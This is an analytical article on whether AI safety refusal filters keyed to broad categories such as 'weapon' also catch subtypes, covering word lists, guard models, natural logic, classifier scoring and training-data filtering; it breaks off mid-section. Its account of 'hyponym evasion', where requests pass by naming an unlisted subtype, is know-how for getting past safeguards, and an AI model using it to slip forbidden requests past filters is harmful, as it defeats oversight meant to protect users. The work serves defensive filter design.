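# Do refusal filters keyed to a broad category catch its subtypes? Hyponymy and the coverage of AI safety filters

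## Hypernyms, hyponyms and refusal filters

Hyponymy is the relation between a word for a kind of thing and a word for a broader kind that includes it. "Sword" is a hyponym, or subtype, of "weapon", and "weapon" is the hypernym of "sword". This matters for AI safety because developers usually describe in broad terms what a system must refuse. A refusal filter is any mechanism that blocks or declines requests in a forbidden category. The people who set one up seldom list every weapon, but write "weapons" and expect the filter to cover swords, crossbows and muskets.

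Suppose an operator sets a filter to block every request about a weapon, then tests it with three harmless questions about a medieval sword, a kitchen knife and a water pistol. Under this rule, the filter should block the sword question, even though it is harmless, and allow the water pistol question, because a water pistol is a toy. A kitchen knife is made for cutting vegetables, but people sometimes injure each other with one, so whether the filter should block that question depends on whether "weapon" means something made for fighting or anything used for it. The filter's actual behavior depends on how the operator specified the category. Some filters would block none of the three questions, and others would block the water pistol question but allow the sword question.

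### The relation and its neighbours

Cann's *Sense Relations* (2011), a survey article for linguists, gives the usual test for whether one noun is a hyponym of another, which is whether "X is a kind of Y" makes sense. "A horse is a kind of animal" does, but "an animal is a kind of horse" does not. Two words are co-hyponyms, or siblings, if they share a hypernym and neither is a hyponym of the other. For example, "sword" and "crossbow" are siblings under "weapon".

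A precise definition of hyponymy needs two more terms. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to; for "cat", that is every past, present and future cat. The sense of the word is the property by which someone can tell that a thing is a cat. Cann defines hyponymy over properties: X is a hyponym of Y if anything that had the property X expresses would also have the property Y expresses. In symbols, X(x) → Y(x) for every x that could exist, whether or not any does. Cann points out that a definition by extensions alone, which requires only that the set of Xs be a subset of the set of Ys, goes wrong for words that have a sense but apply to nothing, such as "phoenix" and "light sabre". The extension of "light sabre" is the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so a light sabre would be a kind of weapon and also a kind of flower. Filters need the definition over properties too,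 because people ask chatbots about fictional weapons.

Several other relations resemble hyponymy. Synonymy is hyponymy in both directions, since every sofa is a settee and every settee is a sofa. The relation of part to whole supports different inferences. Anyone who saw a lamb saw an animal, but someone who saw a finger did not necessarily see the hand. A hilt is likewise part of a sword and not a kind of weapon. Other things are merely associated with weapons. Holsters, armouries and fencing lessons turn up in the same texts, but a holster is a kind of case. A ban on weapons therefore implies a ban on swords but not on holsters, so an operator who wants to block holsters as well has to add them to the rule.

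### Four ways of giving a filter its category

The simplest filter matches words. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one in Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. The filter blocks prompts and responses that contain an exact match for a listed word or phrase of up to three words. If the only entry is "weapon", a question that mentions only a sword, a kitchen knife or a water pistol passes because it doesn't contain that word.

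The operator can instead list the subtypes, and Bedrock accepts up to 10,000 entries. If the list includes "sword" and "pistol", the filter blocks the sword question and also the water pistol question, because "water pistol" contains "pistol". It blocks the kitchen knife question only if someone entered "knife". The operator has to identify which subtypes belong to the category, and the filter doesn't cover any they forget.

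A third method is a written definition. To set up a "denied topic" in the same product, a user provides a name, a definition of at most 200 characters that should cover the topic and its subtopics, and optionally up to five sample phrases, according to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*. AWS describes a topic as a theme or subject and advises against using one to catch individual words. A theme is wider than a kind, so a conversation about holsters could well belong to the theme of weapons, though a holster is not a weapon.

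Safety policies also tend to forbid acts rather than objects. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early safety classifier from Meta, defines a category called "Guns & Illegal Weapons". It covers statements that encourage or help with crimes such as illegally acquiring, making or using guns and illegal weapons, with explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons as examples. None of the three test questions falls under it, because none involves a crime. Many cases therefore depend on the rest of the definition, not just on whether an object counts as a gun or an illegal weapon.

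The last method is to supply labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers traditionally collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts, label them under a policy and train a classifier on them. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts, so if the unsafe set has many texts about swords and none about crossbows, the classifier is not guaranteed to label crossbows unsafe.

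Microsoft's *Custom categories*, the documentation for a commercial service of this sort, sets a minimum of 50 positive examples and a maximum of 5,000. A language model enlarges the set before training. Microsoft tells customers to test the trained filter on content that was not in the training data. That is sound advice, but new sentences about swords would satisfy it. Testing whether a filter catches unfamiliar subtypes requires a held-out subtype, one that the developer left out of the training data or the definition.

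In practice, developers mix the methods. Llama Guard was trained on labelled examples and also uses the definitions in its instructions. An operator can add a new category by supplying its name alone, a name and description, or a name and description with two to four examples, some of them harmless texts that look harmful. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a more recent classifier whose standard instructions list 23 risk categories by name only, including "Dangerous Weapons". The instructions can also include a written policy that adjusts what a category covers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff turned definitions into examples. They wrote rules separating allowed from restricted biology, produced training data from those rules and retrained the classifier on it.

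OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the operator's policy as input each time it classifies something, so it needs no category-specific training. OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples could still outperform it.

### Guard models and trained refusal

Llama Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are guard models, which are separate language models that classify prompts or responses as allowed or forbidden. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement as a function g that takes the user's query x and returns one label from the set {Safe, Risk₁, …, Riskₖ}. If g(x) = Safe, the output is the answering model's usual reply, f(x). For any other label, the output is a fixed refusal. In a softer variant, the guard passes its label and an explanation to the answering model, which then determines the response. According to *TRACE*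 (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

Trained refusal uses no second model. The developer trains the answering model itself to decline certain requests, so the category exists only as a tendency in the same weights that produce the answers, and nobody can edit its definition directly. An operator can edit the definition if a separate guard model takes its categories from written instructions. Inan and colleagues trained their guard to follow such edits. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the guard's instructions and changed the correct label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories it was given.

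Large developers use both layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, including classifiers outside the answering model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers run on every request to the Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2, and that most blocked requests go to a less capable model rather than being refused.

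### Recall, precision, over-refusal and coverage

A filter can miss forbidden requests and block harmless ones. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that it blocks, and precision is the share of blocked requests that were forbidden. Over-refusal is blocking a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

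A filter's coverage is the share of requests about a category's subtypes that it catches, measured for each subtype and overall. A hypothetical test of the weapon filter shows why the figures for each subtype matter.

| Requests about | Status under the rule | Sent | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swords | forbidden | 90 | 90 |
| Crossbows | forbidden | 10 | 0 |
| Water pistols | harmless | 200 | 10 |

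Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is also 90%, since 90 of the 100 blocked requests were forbidden, and the over-refusal rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. All three figures look respectable, but coverage is 100% for swords and 0% for crossbows. Each crossbow request is a case of hyponym evasion, meaning that it passes because it names a subtype the filter does not connect with the category. Recall is as high as 90% because the tester sent nine sword requests for every crossbow request, and with equal numbers it would have been 50%.

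Precision also changes with the traffic, even if the filter stays the same. If 2,000 water pistol questions arrive and the filter still blocks 5% of them, it blocks 100 harmless requests, and precision drops to 90 out of 190, about 47%.

Developers mostly publish figures for broad categories or for all categories combined. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's answering model, without the outside classifiers, on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its responses avoided assisting the harm in 94.67% of cases, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of that difference came from one area, illegal substances, which can't be seen from the overall figure alone. Adding the written instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer site raised Fable 5.1's figure to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless but sensitive questions rose from 0% to 0.34%.

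Test sets can also be too small to break down by subtype. Of the 13,997 labelled prompts used to train and test Llama Guard, 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons. Inan and colleagues kept a random quarter of the data for evaluation, which would include about 42 of those weapon prompts. If these were split evenly among guns, explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons, each subtype would have ten or eleven prompts, too few to tell a filter that catches 95% of a subtype from one that catches 80%.

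Developers can protect a filter's recall by choosing a hypernym much broader than the harm they are worried about. Anthropic was worried about biological weapons when it launched Fable 5, so it blocked almost all biology queries and accepted that ordinary users would see many false alarms. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the category with detailed exceptions for benign uses, which in its own testing cut the number of biology requests diverted to another model by about 85%. Dual-use areas such as virology and toxicology remained blocked, and the help page for the Fable models still describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad".

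### Chains, siblings and senses

Whether a broad category covers its subtypes depends on three structural facts about hyponymy. One is that inclusion passes down a chain. A rapier is a kind of sword and a sword is a kind of weapon, so a rule about weapons covers rapiers, and this holds however many steps lie between the two terms. If a filter follows this relation, it should cover specific subtypes as well as it covers general ones.

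Siblings share whatever makes them weapons, but each adds something of its own, which is why Cann describes co-hyponyms as generally incompatible, since no sword is a crossbow. A filter that stops every sword question may be responding to what all weapons share or to blades and hilts, and a tester who sends only sword questions cannot tell which. A word can also have hypernyms in more than one hierarchy, as "mare" falls under both "horse" and "female". Some groups of siblings have no everyday hypernym. Cann's example is walking, running, hopping and crawling, for which English has no single word meaning movement on legs. An operator who wanted to forbid such a group would have to describe it to the filter instead of naming it.

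Third, hyponymy holds between the senses of words, not their spellings. "Punch" is a kind of drink in one sense and a kind of blow in another, so a ban on drinks covers only the first sense.

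## Why a ban on a category implies a ban on its subtypes

An operator who bans weapons may expect the filter to block questions about halberds, which are axes on long poles. That expectation relies on an argument with four premises, in which H is the forbidden category and h is the subtype.

1. The policy forbids help with everything in the extension of H.
2. h is a hyponym of H, in the sense of H that the policy intends.
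3. The filter recognises a request about h as a request about H.
4. The filter gives the same verdict to every request that it recognises as being about H.

If all four are true and the verdict is a block, the filter blocks requests about h.

Premises 1 and 2 determine what the policy forbids, and a person can check them with the policy and a dictionary. They can still be false, because words have several senses and people use "is a kind of" loosely. Premises 3 and 4 are about how a machine behaves, so checking them requires testing it. Premise 3 fails if the filter searches for the word "weapon" and the question mentions only a halberd. Premise 4 fails if a chatbot classifies both swords and halberds as weapons but refuses only the sword questions.

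### Downward entailment

Premise 1 depends on the policy's wording. "No weapons" implies "no swords", but "some weapons" does not imply "some swords". Natural logic, the study of inferences drawn directly from a sentence's wording, explains the difference. A position in a sentence is downward entailing if the sentence stays true whenever a narrower term replaces the one in that position (formally, φ(P) and P′ ⊆ P together imply φ(P′)). In an upward entailing position, the sentence stays true whenever a broader term replaces the original.

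According to van Benthem's *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, medieval logicians already studied both patterns. One of its modern examples is the promise "If you ever feel an ache, I will cure it", which also covers headaches. The word "ever" is a clue that the promise covers subtypes, because "ever" and "at all" generally don't occur in upward entailing positions. Policy writers can quickly check a rule by seeing whether "at all" fits in it. "Answer no questions at all about weapons" is normal English, but "answer some questions at all about weapons" is not.

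The table below applies this idea to five possible rules. It uses the classification of words like "no" and "most" from MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* and from *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019).

| Rule about weapons | Does the same rule about swords follow? |
|---|---|
| Answer no questions about weapons | Yes |
| Refuse every question about weapons | Yes |
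| Answer at most three questions about weapons | Yes |
| Refuse some questions about weapons | No |
| Refuse most questions about weapons | No |

Recall figures behave like the last row of the table, because "the filter blocks 90% of requests about weapons" is a more exact way of saying that it blocks most of them. The filter in the earlier hypothetical test could therefore have 90% recall and still miss every crossbow request.

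These rules are about questions, whereas hyponymy relates swords to weapons, so the argument needs a step connecting the two. Van Benthem discusses the logician De Morgan's inference that because all horses are animals, all horse tails are animal tails. Likewise, because all swords are weapons, all questions about swords are questions about weapons. Superlatives block this step. If a museum owns a cannon heavier than any of its swords, a question about its heaviest sword is not a question about its heaviest weapon. A rule against discussing "the most dangerous weapons" therefore doesn't automatically cover the most dangerous swords.

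MacCartney and Manning turn such patterns into a procedure that changes one sentence into another through single edits, finds the logical relation each edit creates, and combines the results. They use it to show that "We were not permitted to smoke" contradicts "We smoked Cuban cigars". Deleting "permitted to" gives "We did not smoke", which on their account follows from the original. Deleting "not" gives the opposite, "We smoked". Adding "Cuban cigars" makes that more specific, so the result still contradicts the original.

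The same edits turn "The chatbot was not permitted to discuss weapons" into a sentence that contradicts "The chatbot discussed antique swords". Deleting "permitted to" is the doubtful step, because it is valid only if whoever is under a ban obeys it. People sometimes smoke where they are not permitted to, and chatbots sometimes discuss what their policies forbid. In the argument about filters, premises 3 and 4 have to justify the step from a ban to compliance.

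A ban on a category covers its subtypes, but a ban on one subtype does not cover the others, so an operator who has banned only swords has not banned crossbows. In MacCartney and Manning's examples, refusing to dance entails refusing to tango, but refusing to tango implies nothing about waltzing.

The rules are definite enough for a conventional program to follow. When evaluated on FraCaS, a collection of inference problems, MacCartney and Manning's program NatLog answered all but one of the quantifier problems correctly. Language models learn how "no" and "not" work from text, and their results are less consistent. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models simple negation problems. Three scored above 85% on all the tests, while the other four scored below 60% when the two sentences in a problem described different events. None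 of the tests replaced a word with one of its subtypes.

### Inherited exemptions

Policies often have exceptions, like those in Anthropic's biology safeguards, and subtypes inherit these too. Suppose the rule is "no weapons except museum pieces". A museum sword is a kind of weapon and also a kind of museum piece. "Every museum piece is exempt" is downward entailing in "museum piece", so it implies that every museum sword is exempt.

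If E is the exempt class, the policy forbids only the members of H that are not in E, written H \ E. It forbids the part of any subtype h that lies outside E, or h \ E, which is empty if h is "museum sword" and includes only some swords if h is "sword". Hyponymy still holds, since a museum sword is still a weapon. The first premise fails, because the policy no longer forbids everything in H.

An exemption can therefore be too broad in the same way as a ban. "Except museum pieces" also exempts a working musket in a museum, which the rule-maker may not have intended. The rule-maker could add an exception to the exception, as in "no weapons except museum pieces other than firearms". A museum sword stays exempt, but the ban now covers every kind of museum firearm, including muskets and pistols.

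Van Benthem tracks such layers with a method that works like multiplying signs. A term under one negation is in a negative position, where a narrower term can replace it. A second negation makes the position positive, and a third makes it negative again. In the musket rule, "weapons" is negative, "museum pieces" is positive and "firearms" is negative.

The signs depend on how the reader groups the words. Van Benthem's example is "Johan harmed no men and ladies", where "no" may or may not apply to the ladies. A policy that reads "discuss no weapons and toys" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could either forbid or instruct the chatbot to discuss toys.

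Exceptions also differ in whether they require the filter to allow the exempt items. "Every student but John came" entails that John did not come, as Hirsch notes in *An Unexceptional Semantics for Expressions of Exception*. By the same reasoning, "refuse every weapon question but those about museum pieces" requires the filter not to refuse the museum questions. Other phrases, such as "except for", can take the museum questions out of the ban and leave their treatment open, so refusing one would be unnecessary but would not break the rule. An operator who wants to count over-refusals has to decide which meaning was intended.

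### Scores and thresholds

A classifier does not have to follow this logic. It typically computes a score between 0 and 1 for each class and assigns a request to every class whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose a filter has separate outputs for "weapon" and "sword", each with a threshold of 0.5, and a question about a rapier scores 0.40 for "weapon" and 0.80 for "sword". The filter classifies the question as "sword" but not "weapon", so if it blocks only "weapon", the question passes.

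A classifier can score "sword" higher than "weapon" because the two outputs are separate numbers. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) calls it a "hierarchy violation" whenever a subclass scores higher than a class above it. Scores of 0.70 for "weapon" and 0.90 for "sword" are a violation even though both pass a threshold of 0.5, because only "sword" would pass a threshold of 0.8.

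Models make this kind of mistake. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested vision-language models on about a million multiple-choice questions that asked for an object's category at each level of a taxonomy. On images of artifacts, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right label at the narrowest level 86.05% of the time but was right at every level for only 27.57% of the images. So for about two thirds of the images it labeled correctly at the narrowest level, it got at least one broader category wrong.

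GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the test was strict because the wrong options were the labels most similar to the image and one mistake anywhere on the path counted as a failure. A model would therefore miss any particular hypernym less often than these figures suggest. But *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) also describes existing vision-language models as often right at the narrowest level and wrong at intermediate ones.

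A model can also encode the fact that a sword is a weapon without using it in a task. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models with versions that had additional training on images. They asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. They also asked questions about written scenes using a hypernym, such as whether a scene with a dog contained any mammals. In most pairs, the two versions did about equally well on the direct questions, but the version trained on images usually did better on the scenes. Further analysis suggested that the training had improved how the models used their knowledge of categories but had barely changed the knowledge itself. Checking that a guard model correctly answers whether a halberd is a weapon therefore doesn't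 test premise 3.

Psychologists ask whether people extend a property of a category equally to all its members, a question similar to Premise 4. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested this on four open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They told a model that a category, such as toys, was "daxable", a made-up property, then asked whether dolls were daxable. Half of the items were not members of the category. The models answered correctly 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also leaned more towards "yes" for items that were more similar to the category. The experiment did not test forbidden categories, but if a prohibition spreads in the same way, it would be less likely to extend to unusual weapons than to typical ones.

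Filters trained on examples must generalise in another direction, from one subtype to its siblings. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) found that models that learned a property of one invented item generalised it more to items in the same category than to items in other categories. With the same amount of training data, however, larger models generalised less, possibly because they memorised the individual facts.

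### Making the parent's score follow its children

Developers can rule out hierarchy violations. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz add a final step to the network, which replaces the score of each class with the highest score found among that class and its subclasses:

score(A) = max { s(B) : B ∈ D(A) }

Here s(B) is the network's raw score for class B, and D(A) is the set containing A and all the subclasses listed under it. In the rapier example, the score for "weapon" rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the filter blocks the question. A parent's score is now at least as high as any of its children's scores, so a question that reaches a given threshold for "sword" also reaches it for "weapon". *GHiML* (2026), which presents a system for classifying seabed images, still uses this method and calls it the predominant framework for such problems.

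Lowering the child's score to the parent's would also make the scores consistent. The rapier question would then score 0.40 for both classes, but the filter would still let it through.

Taking the maximum creates a problem during training. Suppose a training example is about a crossbow, which is a weapon but not a sword, and its raw scores are 0.1 for "weapon" and 0.3 for "sword". The final weapon score is the larger of the two, 0.3. Ordinary training can increase it only by increasing the sword score, because the derivative of the loss is about −1.9 for the sword score and 0 for the raw weapon score. The network would therefore learn to label a crossbow as a sword.

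Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss function. When an example belongs to the parent class, a child's score now counts towards the parent's only if the example also belongs to the child. In the crossbow example, the derivatives become about 1.4 for "sword" and −10 for "weapon", so training lowers the "sword" score and raises the "weapon" score. The full method outperformed earlier ones on 20 standard datasets.

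None of this enables a filter to recognise an unfamiliar subtype. Suppose the classes are "weapon", "sword" and "crossbow", and a question about a halberd gets raw scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. The final score for "weapon" is the highest of these, 0.30, which is below the threshold, so the question passes. The scores are consistent, since the parent's is at least as high as any child's, but the maximum covers only listed subclasses, and "halberd" is not listed. Adding it helps only if the network has learned to give halberd questions a high halberd score. Otherwise, the filter catches the question only if the raw score for "weapon" is high enough, or if the network wrongly gives "sword" or "crossbow" a high score.

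A classifier can easily satisfy the consistency constraint without blocking anything, by giving every class a score of 0 for every request. The constraint also requires a separate score for each subtype, which a guard model that returns only a broad category label doesn't provide.

### Coverage as a weighted sum

If the subtypes divide the category without overlapping, a filter's overall coverage is

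C = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where wᵢ is subtype i's share of the forbidden requests and rᵢ is the filter's recall for that subtype. The shares add up to 1. Swords and rapiers can't both be on the list, since each rapier request would count twice.

Suppose 1% of forbidden requests are about halberds and the rest are about other weapons. The filter catches 10% of the halberd requests and 99% of the others. Then C = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.9811, or about 98.1%. But of every 10,000 forbidden requests, the filter misses 99 of the 9,900 about other weapons and 90 of the 100 about halberds, so almost half of the misses are about halberds.

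A developer who looks only at C has little reason to fix the low recall for halberds. Raising it from 10% to 99% would increase C by 0.89 percentage points. Raising recall for the other weapons from 99% to 99.9% would increase C by almost exactly as much, but recall for halberds would still be 10%.

Traffic can also change after a test. If users notice that halberd questions get answers and other weapon questions don't, some may switch to asking about halberds. If halberds rose to 20% of forbidden requests, C would fall to 81.2% even if the filter stayed the same.

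The formula also shows how much an overall figure can guarantee about a single subtype. The misses for one subtype cannot exceed all the misses together, so w(1 − r) ≤ 1 − C, which gives

r ≥ 1 − (1 − C)/w

If C is 98.11%, a subtype that makes up half the traffic must have a recall of at least 96.2%, and one that makes up a tenth must have a recall of at least 81.1%. For a subtype that makes up less than 1.89% of the traffic, the bound is negative, so its recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

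Even with a separate figure for halberds, we could not tell whether premise 3 or premise 4 had failed. If the filter blocks only requests it recognises as being about weapons, its recall for a subtype is the share of requests it recognises multiplied by the share of recognised requests it blocks. A recall of 10% could mean that it recognises one halberd request in ten and blocks all of those, or that it recognises every halberd request and blocks one in ten. More training examples about halberds might fix the first problem, but the second requires a change in how the system responds to weapons it already recognises.

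## Filters that match words and lists of subtypes

A filter that only matches words treats every request containing a listed string the same way. Premise 4 therefore always holds for it, and whenever it misses a request about a subtype, premise 3 has failed. Evading such a filter is therefore the simplest case of hyponym evasion.

### Matching strings

A filter whose only entry is "weapon" catches "chemical weapon" but not "crossbow", and few subtypes have names that contain the word. HyperDic's online dictionary entry *weapon* lists 19 direct subtypes, including bows, spears and flamethrowers, which have 33 names counting synonyms. The only name that contains "weapon" is "weapon of mass destruction", and the filter would miss its abbreviation, "WMD".

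Operators also have to choose how strictly to match. A whole-word filter for "weapon" misses even the plural. A substring filter catches "weapons", "weaponry" and "bioweapon", but short entries can turn up inside unrelated words. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) removes mentions of a chosen animal from AI-written training text, and uses whole-word matching because "cat" occurs in "concatenate" and "catalogue". Neither kind of matching would catch "Siamese", which names a kind of cat but doesn't contain the string "cat".

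Another filter in the same work avoids this problem. When the text is supposed to be a short list of colours or minerals, the filter discards it if any item is outside a permitted vocabulary. This excludes every animal, including any the researchers didn't think of. The approach works for lists of at most ten colours, but a chatbot that accepted only a few hundred words would be of little use.

### Expanding "weapon" into its subtypes

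With a dictionary that records hyponymy, listing a category's subtypes becomes a mechanical procedure:

1. Choose the intended sense of the category word.
2. Collect its direct hyponyms.
3. Collect the hyponyms of those, and continue until no sense has any more.
4. Add every name of every sense to the filter's list.

WordNet, a database begun at Princeton University in 1985, groups words that share a meaning and contains the necessary links from each group to broader and narrower ones.

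Open English Wordnet, a version that volunteers now maintain, gives two senses for the noun "weapon". The first is "any instrument or instrumentality used in fighting or hunting", and the second is a means of persuading or arguing. The operator here wants the first. Because links connect senses rather than spellings, later steps stay within the chosen meaning. For example, expanding "gun" adds firearms but not the accelerator pedal, another sense of "gun".

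NLTK, a widely used Python library, can list direct hyponyms with a single command, as its *Sample usage for wordnet* shows. In its example, "dog" has two hypernyms, "canine" and "domestic animal", so a program can reach the same sense by two routes and should check for duplicates before counting.

The 19 direct hyponyms come from the HyperDic entry, whose wording matches WordNet's. The next table traces two of them, guns and weapons of mass destruction, to narrower subtypes. It combines HyperDic's entries for *gun* and *nerve gas* with entries from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words that links to WordNet.

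| Steps below "weapon" | Gun branch | Chemical branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gun | weapon of mass destruction |
| 2 | firearm and 10 others | chemical weapon |
| 3 | pistol, rifle, shotgun and 6 others | poison gas, tear gas, pepper spray, chemical bomb |
| 4 | | mustard gas, nerve gas |
| 5 | | two kinds of nerve agent |

These 31 senses and the other 17 direct hyponyms make 48. Only two, "weapon of mass destruction" and "chemical weapon", have "weapon" in their main name. The full tree is larger, because this count leaves out whatever is below swords, bows and the other branches. The tree has at least five levels below "weapon".

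Poison gas is three steps down in the tree. It has a second parent, "gas", so a filter expanded from "gas" would cover it too.

The tree does not include bombs as a class. HyperDic places "bomb" under "explosive device" and "weaponry", and neither leads to "weapon". ConceptNet's *explosive device* lists explosive devices as a kind of device. "Weaponry" means weapons considered collectively, and HyperDic records a weapon as a part of weaponry. The expanded list contains "chemical bomb", which ConceptNet's *chemical weapon* lists as a subtype, but not "bomb" by itself, so a question about a time bomb would pass the filter.

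The operator could start from "weaponry" instead. That would add bombs, ammunition and field artillery, along with the 29 direct subtypes of "bomb", such as the stink bomb. But it would drop the whole "weapon" branch, because "weapon" is listed as a part of "weaponry", not a subtype. Covering both swords and bombs requires two starting points, and nothing in the expansion procedure shows the operator that a second is needed.

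The direct hyponyms of "weapon" include "knife", defined as a weapon with a handle and a sharply pointed blade, but not "kitchen knife". Being a weapon is part of that definition, but whether a kitchen knife is a weapon is in doubt. The filter still blocks the question because "kitchen knife" contains "knife".

The tree also includes things that an operator may not want. One subtype of "gun" is the Quaker gun, a dummy usually made of wood. Pepper spray is under "chemical weapon", which is under "weapon of mass destruction", so expanding either term adds pepper spray. Adding every synonym causes more false matches, since the names for a sword include "steel" and "brand".

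### Automatic expansion in medical searches

Expansion works well in MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research articles. A search for a MeSH heading in PubMed, the library's search engine, includes articles under narrower headings by default. Librarians call this "exploding" the heading.

Suppose an article's title and abstract mention only melanoma, a skin cancer. The index puts it under the MeSH heading "Melanoma", which falls under the broader heading "Neoplasms" (tumours). A search for the heading "Neoplasms" will find the article, but a search for the word "neoplasms" in titles and abstracts will miss it.

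MeSH gives each heading one or more tree numbers, which make the expansion easy. World Of Taxonomy's *Weapons*, an online copy of one MeSH entry, lists the number J01.637.870. Narrower headings have numbers that begin with this number, so a program can find all of them by comparing prefixes.

Expansion works because the index already connects each article with the right concepts. Once an article has the heading "Melanoma", the search engine doesn't need to recognise the disease from its wording. Expansion doesn't help find articles without headings. Requests to a chatbot arrive without headings, so a filter has to do the indexing itself. Expanding "weapon" gives the filter a list of concepts to look for, but it still has to recognise them in the user's wording.

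### Term lists that filter training data

AI developers use similar lists to remove unwanted material from training data. These filters discard documents instead of refusing requests, but they must also recognise a category in text that may mention only its subtypes. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs use at least basic data filtering as part of their safety work.

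O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that could help someone create a biological threat. They built their list of terms from 15,231 scientific papers on such topics. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked each term's relevance on its own. The researchers kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in papers on the unwanted topics. The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of the 6,178 terms on the final list.

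On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. On a second set, which also included web documents, recall was 98.21% and precision 44.02%. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the list probably catches the vast majority of relevant documents.

These figures support that conclusion for scientific papers but provide little evidence about web pages. The researchers took the web documents from those that the list had already flagged, so the test excluded any relevant page with fewer than two listed terms, and the list couldn't miss any of the pages that remained. The first set had 9,782 relevant texts, of which the list caught 98.02%. Adding 1,027 relevant web documents, all of them caught, gives exactly 98.21%.

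The figures also do not guarantee coverage of each subtopic. By the bound in the previous section, a subtopic that made up 1% of the first test set could have zero recall even though overall recall was 98.02%. The terms and the test papers also came from the same collection, so the test did not hold out any subtopic.

Unlike a hyponym expansion, the list also includes words that tend to appear in the same papers as the unwanted topics. A published sample of 100 terms includes some kinds of virus, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that makes fireflies glow. These associated words can make up for missing subtypes, since a long paper about an unlisted virus will probably mention two listed laboratory methods. But a one-sentence question to a chatbot may contain only the name of the virus, so a list with high recall on whole documents could do much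 worse on short requests.

The researchers added a second stage partly because the list had low precision. They trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to classify the documents that the list had flagged. The classifier discarded a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, a very low threshold. In the final phase of training, which used more specialised data, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two stages together removed 4.96%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages would have removed only 2.02%.

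The second stage cannot rescue anything the list missed, because it sees only flagged documents. For any subtype, the recall of the whole pipeline is

r = r_list × r_classifier

where r_classifier is the classifier's recall on the relevant documents it receives. If the list flags 20% of documents about some subtype, the pipeline can't catch more than 20%, however good the classifier is. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this limit because looking up strings is very cheap. More than 90% of the documents never reached the classifier, and the whole filtering process added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

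Both versions lowered the trained models' average score on two tests of the unwanted biology, from 39.66% without filtering to 29.90% with the list alone and 30.50% with both stages throughout training. Average scores on general tests were 56.05% without filtering, 55.53% with the list alone and 57.37% with both stages. So the classifier let many more documents back into training without restoring much of the unwanted knowledge, although small differences between single models may be due to chance.

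Researchers can also write a list by hand. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used one to remove discussions of AI turning against people, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The designers aimed to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labelled set of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because they designed the list around those 230 documents, catching them all wouldn't show that the list catches new ones. The terms that triggered the filter most often included "Machine Learning" and "Neural Networks", which are also common in ordinary technical writing.

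Classifiers are an alternative to keyword filters for broad categories. *Position* (2026), an essay on how alignment methods can serve censorship, says that keyword filters are better suited to removing specific facts or events, while trained classifiers can remove more abstract concepts. But classifiers can still miss subtypes. *DETER* (2026), which trains models to suppress medical knowledge, leaves open what effect missed subdomains have. It used the same classifier to select the training data and to define some of the test data, and it warns that the two may share blind spots. If the classifier doesn't recognise texts about some branch of medicine, it leaves them in the training data and doesn't label them as medical in the test, so the test won't reveal the gap.

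### What the filters left for guard models

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters used on training data by running them on web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two were classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The researchers then gave three guard models 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged.

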